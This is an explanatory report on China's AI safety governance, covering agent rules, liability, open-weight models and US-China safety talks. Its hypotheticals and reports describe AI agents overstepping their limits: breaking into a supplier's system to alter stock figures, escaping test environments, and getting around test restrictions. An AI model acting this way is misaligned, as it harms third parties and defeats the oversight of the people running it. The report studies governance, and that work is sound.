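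According to Outlook India, developers should also tell users about the decisions an agent makes by itself, and users should keep the final say. This is sensible when an agent makes a large payment or deletes a database, but harder to apply to small steps. People use agents to avoid approving each step, and someone who has to confirm 200 actions a day will soon stop reading them.

Reuters, in The Straits Times, calls the policy "guidelines" but also says it "requires" developers to act. Either way, a duty to improve is difficult to enforce unless regulators define what level of safety is sufficient. Officials are drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety that could define this. Brian Tse of Concordia AI said the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. It could, for example, require operators to be able to stop an agent within a set time, which inspectors could measure.

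The rules on companion chatbots took effect on 15 July 2026. According to the South China Morning Post, ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable their humanlike custom agents as the date approached. The companies evidently take binding rules seriously, even when the rules concern a narrow class of products. But these rules address the harm a chatbot might do to a lonely user. They may not cover a model that can attack a power grid, because such a model may have no companion features.

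The courts can make companies pay for harm that regulators failed to prevent. Sacks reports that in September 2026 the Supreme People's Court ruled that producers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for harm to people's safety or property. Her examples include self-driving cars and software that charges some customers more than others. Chinese academics with government connections have also proposed shifting the burden of proof, so that an AI provider would have to show it was not responsible. This would greatly help injured people, who usually can't examine the model or its records.

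The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to be careful with ordinary products, but it works less well for the most severe dangers. A company that caused a disaster might not have enough money to pay the victims, so the size of the possible damage would not fully influence how much it spent on safety.

### The safety association

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes after the Bletchley summit in 2023, and China launched its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in Paris in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions. Its members include Tsinghua University, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Lab and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute.

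Tsinghua is central to the association, which uses the university's address and telephone number. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying all work there. Fu, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, leads the university's centre for international security. She is not on the association's website, but she announced its creation in Paris and in a newspaper article, where she wrote that it had government support. Singer and colleagues consider this claim credible but could not establish exactly how the association is related to the government.

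The Chinese association's main job is to represent China in talks with foreign governments and safety institutes, and it also advises the Chinese government. In June 2025 it did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget. It did not test models itself, and its website seemed to exist only in English. The British institute, by contrast, began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, and it tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a beginner carry out a cyberattack.

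Competition within China helps explain the choice of a network. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a national safety institute. Some people took the July decision as a further sign of interest from China's leaders, and in the following months several groups tried to become the official institute. New bodies opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and people set up websites claiming to represent China's institute. A network allowed the government to include the main candidates without choosing between them.

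The known rivals were research institutions, but ministries back some of them, and several ministries wanted to lead on AI. The industry ministry oversees one unexpected member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, which coordinates industry associations and has little connection with AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent development interests. They also think the National Development and Reform Commission might have sponsored the association. Rivalry between ministries is therefore a plausible reason for the loose structure, though there is no direct evidence that officials chose it for this reason.

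The association's name reflects the same compromise, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the association as a possible "kernel" of something larger, because other Chinese efforts against catastrophic AI risks were still at an early stage. The association gives foreign institutes someone to talk to, but it can't provide the monitoring Xi asked for unless the government gives it staff and money or lets it direct the testing its members already do.

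### When an agent acts outside its instructions

Suppose a furniture maker in Foshan uses an AI agent to order timber. A software company in Shenzhen sells the agent, which runs on a model from a third company. A supplier's website rejects an order because the timber is out of stock. Without being told to, the agent breaks into the supplier's computers and changes the stock figures so that the order will go through.

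Under the May 2026 policy, the developer should be able to find out what the agent has done. Here, both the software company and the company that made the model could count as the developer. The software company can see the agent's actions only if it receives records from the furniture maker's computers, and the company that made the model may receive nothing. The supplier might be the first to notice that something is wrong, without knowing that an AI was responsible.

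The developer should also be able to step in and block the agent. The furniture maker has the final say over the agent's decisions and could switch it off if someone is awake and the agent has reported what it is doing. Recovery is harder. The software company can restore the agent to an earlier state, but the damage is in the supplier's system, which the software company has no right to enter.

For the next step, the company could use TC260's September 2025 guide to AI emergencies. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* explains that the guide helps providers carry out the 2023 rules on generative AI. The guide lists ten categories of incident, including data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). In the draft,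 which Digital Policy Alert also summarised, a response team assesses the incident, places it in one of four grades from "general" to "particularly severe", and activates the matching plan.

The guide is practical advice and doesn't by itself oblige anyone to tell the government. The 2023 rules require providers to report illegal content, which doesn't include break-ins. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents may require the supplier or the software company to notify the authorities. It is less clear whether the report would have to mention that an AI agent had acted on its own, which is what other users of the agent most need to know.

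The grading creates another problem. MLex reports that a company grades an incident by the importance of the AI service and data involved and by the seriousness of the losses, and the draft also counted harm to society. This incident would probably get a low grade because the agent changed only a few stock figures. But the same agent might also be working in a hospital or a bank, where similar behaviour could do great harm. An early warning system needs to catch such incidents while the damage is still small.

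If the supplier sues, the Supreme People's Court's ruling suggests that the software company, which sold the agent, would be responsible, and perhaps also the company that made the model. Both could argue that the furniture maker had the final say and should have set tighter permissions. Without access to the agent's records, the supplier would have to prove what happened, unless judges or legislators adopt the proposal to shift the burden of proof.

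The rules cover less if the agent never reaches a customer. The 2023 rules exempt research and internal use, and TC260 wrote its emergency guide for services. If the agent escaped from the test environment during an AI laboratory's internal testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, it is unclear from public documents who could order the laboratory to stop the experiment before the agent had damaged anything.

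A 2025 report by Chinese experts for the World Internet Conference, a body close to the CAC, proposed international emergency protocols, including suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment. Concordia AI thought the report could influence the CAC. So far these are ideas for international cooperation, and the government would need a separate legal basis to stop dangerous research within China.

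### Do Chinese developers test for severe risks?

An industry alliance guided by the industry ministry issued the December 2024 safety pledge, whose seventeen signatories include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. On the sidelines of the 2025 Paris meeting, 01.AI and MiniMax joined Zhipu in signing the Seoul commitments, under which developers promise to set risk thresholds and to act if a model crosses them.

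Published evidence of testing is much rarer. SemiAnalysis found safety results for 3.6 per cent of Chinese model releases, or only about 31 releases in almost six years. Many of the others may have been small models with little potential for harm. But a promise about risk thresholds is hard to check when outsiders cannot see how close a model came to them. According to VOA, Singer told Reuters that China's system for evaluating catastrophic risks was newer and less mature than America's, and that AI incidents in China might go unreported.

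Some of the missing work takes place outside the companies, where CAICT, the Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI evaluate models. Singer and colleagues report that these organizations' tests cover risks ranging from damage to China's national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. The quality of the tests is not always clear. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. According to Concordia AI, Chinese researchers also published papers in 2025 on measuring the risk that agents copy themselves and on making models forget harmful knowledge.

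Such tests are also difficult to keep up to date. The newsletter ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* checked three important Chinese safety benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, and found that only CAICT's seemed to be updated regularly. An old benchmark can make a new model look safe because developers have learned to pass it or it doesn't cover the model's new abilities.

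CAICT, a state institute that would probably do some of the monitoring, acknowledged in a January 2026 report that defences for AI were still at an exploratory stage, that testing had become harder and that traditional management methods did not fit the new risks well. It said industry urgently needed a more systematic framework for action.

Concordia AI has tried to track the risks from outside. It launched the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform on 19 July 2026 and reported the following month that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". The platform is closer to technology monitoring in Xi's sense than anything the safety association was doing in mid-2025. But Concordia AI is not a regulator, so developers are free to ignore any warning it publishes.

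Kimi K3 got around the restrictions in the British test, which shows that independent evaluators can find serious problems in Chinese models. The test does not show what Moonshot knew before releasing the model, or whether Chinese officials had looked for the same behaviour.

### Models that anyone can download

Most of China's controls depend on a company continuing to run the AI after launch. Regulators can order a chatbot's provider to correct or suspend its service, but they can't do the same for copies of an open-weight model running on thousands of private computers. A company that only publishes a model's parameters may not count as offering a service to the Chinese public, in which case the registration rules would not apply to it.

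The problem is more serious because so many people rely on these models. According to the Trivium China Podcast, about 70 per cent of the derivative models on Hugging Face, those made by adapting an existing model, are now built on a Chinese one. Many of the developers who adapt these Chinese models have presumably never dealt with a Chinese regulator.

Yoshua Bengio has warned that openly releasing increasingly powerful models could lead to catastrophe. In her article presenting the safety association, Fu Ying responded to him, accepting that open models may be easier to misuse but arguing that their transparency makes problems easier to detect. Under Chinese standards that build on this idea, outside evaluators and security researchers would test and audit open models, according to The Straits Times.

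Her argument works for monitoring and warning, because anyone can test an open model thoroughly without its developer's permission and publish what they find. But the argument doesn't address emergency response. Once researchers discover that a model can help make a weapon, the developer can correct the next version, but criminals can keep using the copy they already have. Testing for the most dangerous abilities is therefore useful mainly before release.

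In its own paper in Paris, the safety association leans towards stricter control, saying the international community should be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". To do this, a government would sometimes have to stop a developer from publishing a model's parameters, since it could do little about them afterwards.

China's leaders have so far encouraged open release. The State Council promoted an open-source AI ecosystem in its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025. Xi stressed the importance of open source and sharing in a July 2026 speech, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). He also said that AI should always remain under human control, but did not publicly explain how this would apply to a model that its developer can no longer switch off.

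Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks open-weight release has become a geopolitical position for China, and that only a major security incident could change it. Based on Beijing's behavior during the Covid-19 pandemic, she expects that after such an incident it would close access to its models rather than share what had happened. Foreign developers would still have the copies they had downloaded, but they might never learn what had gone wrong with them.

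## Does concern with AI security make China slow down or cooperate?

Concern about AI has led China to delay some products and to open talks with the United States, but there is little sign that it has slowed AI development. Chinese officials often argue that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. A country that falls behind in AI has to buy it from rivals, who may cut off the supply, and will struggle to defend its networks against attackers with better models. Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, made this argument in September 2026, when he listed foreign dominance among his six risks and faster development of Chinese AI among his remedies.

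### Development as a form of security

openDemocracy links China's fear of falling behind to the "Century of Humiliation", the period from the Opium Wars to 1949 when foreign powers repeatedly defeated China and took territory from it. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used words that recalled the opium trade when he said that chip exports would get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". A government that remembers its history this way is unlikely to see pausing AI as the cautious option.

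The State Council's "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 acts on this belief by encouraging factories, hospitals and other existing organisations to use AI. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that the core industries of the "smart economy" were already worth at least 1 trillion yuan. The government's 2017 plan had set the same figure as a 2030 target for the AI industry, though the two figures may not cover the same industries.

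Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment explains how such a programme can exist alongside stricter oversight. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation recorded around the May 2026 summit, he describes a pattern of "control, harness, govern" that the Party first followed with the internet. Between about 2012 and 2014 it brought online speech under control. It then promoted "Internet Plus" to spread online services through the economy, and later addressed the side effects with cybersecurity and personal data laws and an antitrust campaign.

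Sheehan dates the control phase for AI from 2021 to 2023, when regulators dealt with recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots. He sees AI Plus as the second phase and the rules on companion chatbots as the start of the third. The phases overlap more than this sequence suggests, since the rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, after AI Plus had begun. But the pattern explains why officials do not see growth and control as opposites, because they can promote a technology more freely once they are confident that it will not threaten the Party.

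Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China in the Biden White House, expects the third phase to become much harsher. He told ChinaTalk that regulators at first left internet companies alone as long as they censored their users, but later cracked down on the whole sector. AI companies have not yet faced such a crackdown, partly because the government needs them to compete with American ones, but he cannot see how they will avoid it.

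AI Plus could bring that moment closer. Singer points out in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that China may be the first country to face AI's effects on jobs and society at a national scale. The faster a government spreads the technology, the less time it has to notice problems, and the more workplaces a faulty model can affect at once.

Chinese regulators have delayed products when the rules were not ready. In 2023 companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its regulation on generative AI, then released several major products after it took effect that August, according to the Singapore broadcaster Channel NewsAsia. This delayed public release, but companies could keep training better models in the meantime because the regulation exempts research and internal use.

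The government has also accepted slower progress for the sake of independence. Gewirtz says Chinese AI companies want Nvidia's chips, but regulators have forbidden some purchases because they do not want the United States to gain leverage over China. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under licence, because it was building its own. He thought Chinese chips were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent has an interest in playing down a competitor, but if he is even partly right, China's leaders are willing to give up some computing power for security. However, they are worried about dependence on the United States, and a developer with fewer chips does not necessarily build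 safer models.

### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi explained how he wants to combine speed with safety when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, made four observations. In the first, on growth, he called AI a new engine of the world economy and asked countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity". The other three concerned risk, respect for different cultures, and global governance.

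On risk, Xi said AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity". He asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He also mentioned "inherent and secondary risks". The Chinese terms are the same ones TC260 uses for inherent and derivative risks, so his speechwriters evidently knew its AI Safety Governance Framework.

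The speech sounds slightly more cautious in English than in Chinese. In the official English, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". The Chinese phrase is *fazhan he anquan bingzhong* (发展和安全并重), which gives development and security equal weight, according to a bilingual text on the website of Yunnan province's foreign affairs office. Xi then compares AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations had compared it to a wild horse that had bolted.

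The English and Chinese versions also differ on speed. In the English version, Xi says that "with AI advancing at a staggering speed", governments must make oversight precise and keep refining measures against loss of control. In the Chinese version, he says that the faster AI advances, the more precisely governments must judge how far to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve their safeguards. Xi was therefore directly addressing rapid progress, and he called for speeding up the safeguards without suggesting that the technology be slowed down.

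Immediately after calling for human control, Xi asked countries to oppose both "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above others'. He did not name the United States, but China uses similar language about American export controls. The complaint is awkward coming from Xi, whose own doctrine of national security extends to culture, ecology and food. Chinese agencies also cited security when they restricted foreign AI tools in 2026. Still, the complaint is consistent with his call for human control, because a government can want safeguards on powerful models and also object when a rival uses safety as a reason to withhold chips.

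### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In the same speech, Xi announced that the World AI Cooperation Organization had been set up in Shanghai, a year after China proposed it. He presented it as a response to the wishes of the "Global South", or developing countries, and said it would promote both AI development and governance. A participant at the conference told Fortune (2026) that the speech signalled that China could be a reliable partner for these countries and would not let the United States monopolise AI.

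Xi mostly offered them practical help. Over five years, China will provide 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, and help 30 countries use a Chinese system for weather warnings. It will also work with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, to develop centres for applying AI. Xi made these promises on China's behalf and did not say which of them the new organization would carry out.

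The organization could still be useful for safety. Many governments have nobody who can test a model, and a training programme could change that. It could also help countries agree on technical standards, which Xi wants. Chinese standards would then have an advantage because Chinese officials would be teaching the courses.

Xi did not describe any power for the new organization to inspect laboratories, limit the most capable models or punish a country that broke an agreement. Any such rules its members agreed on would have little effect on Anthropic or OpenAI without American support. President Donald Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China says the United Nations should have the main role in governing AI, so the new organization would either support the UN's work or compete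 with it.

### The American calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged American AI companies to slow down so that safeguards and regulators could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI also said progress "should be slower". According to Kendra Schaefer on the Trivium China Podcast, the Trump administration rejected the idea, arguing that the United States should not slow down because China would not.

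The Chinese response was hostile at first. On 13 September Global Times, a Party newspaper, accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook" to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly. A day later, China Daily called the proposals by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared the proposals to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing who may join. The same day, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

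These objections were mainly to the people making the proposal. Anthropic had blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services and campaigned for tighter limits on China's access to AI, so Chinese officials had reason to doubt its motives. China Daily also objected that a global safety framework without China would not be global, a reasonable complaint that a supporter of a slowdown could share.

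Even the harshest editorial, in Global Times, argued that shutting China out of AI innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control". The newspaper may have been using the risk as a debating point, but its argument depends on readers accepting that people could lose control of AI.

Guo was much milder on 15 September. According to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), he said that the incredible speed of AI made it more important to calibrate regulation and promptly strengthen safeguards against AI "getting out of control". He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. His comments on speed closely follow the Chinese text of Xi's July speech, so they are a better guide to settled policy than his irritated remark the day before.

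*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) contrasts this hostility with Chen Yixin's article on the dangers of AI, which appeared the same weekend. But Chen never recommended a slowdown, so he could reject Amodei's proposal without changing his view of the risks.

There is also evidence that China's leaders object to a slowdown itself, not only to those calling for it. They could have proposed their own at the United Nations, where China has considerable influence, but neither Xi's speech nor Guo's statements contain such a proposal. Since early 2026 the government has instead pushed every industry to adopt AI. It relies on outside testing and state-backed standards, and has not suggested putting independent monitors inside AI companies, another of Anthropic's ideas.

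A slowdown would suit the United States, which leads in AI, better than China. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, cited in Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), found that the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March, on a ranking based on users' preferences. That ranking is a poor measure of skills like hacking, where the gap may be wider. But Chinese companies believe they can catch up, and from Beijing's point of view a pause would keep them from doing so.

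Each government can therefore use the other as an excuse. Sacks thinks the United States cannot set international standards as long as Americans cite China's supposed indifference to AI safety as a reason to avoid new safeguards at home.

### From Biden to the September summit

China was reluctant to discuss AI safety with the United States when the Biden administration first proposed it. Gewirtz recalls that Chinese officials were unhappy about export controls and gave the Americans "a cold shoulder". The officials later decided they had little to lose by talking, since other countries expected the two top AI powers to show leadership. In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

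The Trump administration then lost interest, and some of its senior officials openly mocked AI safety. Gewirtz thinks the announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026 changed their minds. Sheehan had the impression that the Americans, more than the Chinese, had put AI on the agenda for the summit in Beijing that May.

At that summit, Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Guo confirmed the dialogue a few days later but spoke more generally of development, governance and the common good.

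Sheehan tentatively suggested to ChinaTalk that China is less afraid than the United States of foreign terrorists using AI to make weapons, because its leaders mostly fear the American state. Gewirtz disagreed. He thinks the Party plans obsessively for catastrophe, and that Chinese officials worried less about such weapons because they doubted what AI could do. If he is right, the two governments' concerns will converge as models improve, whereas Sheehan's view implies that a protocol against terrorists may always matter more to Washington.

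Chinese and US officials held the first talks on AI in the United States in September, during trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". United Daily News reported that Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the talks and agreed to set up a channel for major AI incidents.

Trump and Xi approved the channel when they met in Washington later that month. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) described the visit as "more pomp than substance", though the visit also produced deals on coal and tariffs. The White House announced that the two leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

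### What the incident channel could do

Suppose an AI agent that a Chinese company is testing escapes and shuts down computers at an American port. Officials in Washington might think the Chinese military was responsible. Beijing could use the channel to quickly explain that this was an accident, identify the model and describe how to block it. Washington could do the same if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese bank.

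The White House announcement lacked details needed to make the channel work. The Greek technology site InfoCom reported that it gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

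A government also cannot warn others about accidents it does not know of. In the example, the company would first have to tell Beijing that its agent had escaped, and China's published rules do not clearly require this for internal tests. Beijing would then have to admit the accident to a rival while the damage continued. Trust would matter less if both governments had agreed beforehand which incidents they must report, because staying silent would then break a specific promise.

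After the September summit, China's foreign ministry said it was ready to continue the dialogue, according to Xinhua. But when a reporter asked on 8 October for the date of the new mechanism's first meeting, ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning referred him to the responsible department, the financial news site Wallstreetcn reported. The ministry may not have been in charge, since He Lifeng and Bessent also lead the trade talks and officials prepared the AI dialogue within the same framework.

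This arrangement is useful because both men can reach their leaders quickly, but it also makes it easier to treat AI safety as something to trade for concessions on tariffs or chips. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May that the two governments discuss chip exports in separate meetings to create a better atmosphere for the AI talks.

### What did the Shenzhen meeting produce?

The two leaders met again for about an hour on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), Bessent said both sides planned to use the AI dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two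 countries.

The main result on AI was an understanding about its military use. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This is broader than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. However, VOA reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, so outsiders depend on Bessent's account.

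The Chinese account is compatible with his. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked both countries to communicate and coordinate more closely on AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xi has supported this principle since 2023, but it is too general for a commander to act on.

Bessent's version is also open to interpretation, because he did not define a "major" action and a human could be "involved" by approving a machine's recommendation after a few seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions must remain with people. He also said China's military wants to use AI to decide faster than its enemies. A strict rule on human approval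 would take away some of that advantage.

China was more willing to put its position on military AI in writing with a smaller country. In late November, the Egyptian news site El Balad reported a joint statement in which China and the Netherlands supported stronger multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN. The statement gave China a European partner for its view that rules should come from the UN, but it doesn't require either country to change how it uses AI in war.

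Trump said after the meeting that both he and Xi wanted regulations on AI, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He did not specify which regulations, and his statement is hard to reconcile with his opposition to international rules.

The dispute over technology continued up to the meeting between Xi and Trump. In late October the American government gave notice that civilian agencies had to remove the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from their computer systems. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi still met Trump. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the two holding hands and briefly hugging.

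The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, and the leaders planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The spoken understanding reached in Shenzhen therefore added to an existing process. Officials still had to define an incident and compare tests.

### Will China go further?

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) predicts that each country will make its most important safety decisions at home and for its own reasons, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". He does not expect binding agreements soon, but thinks the two governments can teach each other how to test models for dangerous abilities, such as designing a new disease or evading human control. Some methods would also help a country build more capable models, but he would still share a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more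 capable, even with an adversary.

These talks would not depend on trust. If Chinese officials say they test for a certain danger, American specialists can ask detailed questions and usually find out whether anyone has thought about it seriously. Sheehan believes this could reduce the fear that the other side is ignoring safety to win. The United States could also learn from China's experience registering and testing models, though he does not want it to copy Chinese censorship.

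Bessent's agenda for November is close to what Sheehan recommended. China went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting despite the new chip restrictions, which suggests it had not made looser export controls a condition for talking. Sheehan was too pessimistic about a hotline. He had very low expectations of one in May, but four months later the two governments agreed to an incident channel, though they had yet to show that it worked.

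A binding agreement with inspections would show that Sheehan's forecast was too modest. His approach would face a more serious problem if Chinese officials offered safety measures only in exchange for chips. He thinks the Americans should walk away in that case. His approach also depends on both countries making progress at home. He told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies' tests for severe risks were nowhere near the American level, partly because the companies already had so many government rules to comply with. A working group on AI safety standards under Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Lab, could help improve the tests. If they were no better in a few years, the dialogue would have little Chinese safety work to strengthen.

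Schaefer expects China to regulate AI at home while refusing to accept that its own progress is the problem. She thinks the American and Chinese governments' different starting points will make substantial dialogue difficult. They even disagree about distillation, which American companies treat as copying, while China has begun to argue that banning it is an unfair trade practice.

Her view explains the events of September 2026 better than the theory that China is indifferent to AI's dangers. Within two days, Chinese officials and newspapers attacked the American proposals, and the foreign ministry called for safeguards against loss of control. Her view would be weaker if China accepted a limit on its most capable models at the United States' request, or dropped the mandatory standard for AI agents it has begun drafting. She also expects that Beijing would not share what had happened in a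 serious accident, so a prompt and honest warning about a Chinese model through the incident channel would be strong evidence that she was wrong.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is more hopeful, arguing in its July 2026 memo that China has shown willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. Besides Xi's speech, the memo quotes Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned in January 2025 that "reckless competition" between countries could produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. Ding wanted countries to discuss "robust rules" under the United Nations.

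The memo is good evidence that Chinese leaders want a part in writing the rules, but weaker evidence that they would accept strict limits on China. MIRI's extracts from Xi's speech include his call for measures against loss of control, but leave out his request to seize a historic opportunity and his complaint about national security. None of the leaders it quotes offered to stop training more powerful models.

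If China rejected a verifiable limit that applied equally to it and the United States, that would be strong evidence against MIRI's interpretation. China's refusal to join Amodei's proposed slowdown is a poor test, because the proposal came from a private company and the American government had rejected it too. Trump has shown no interest in offering China an equal, verifiable limit.
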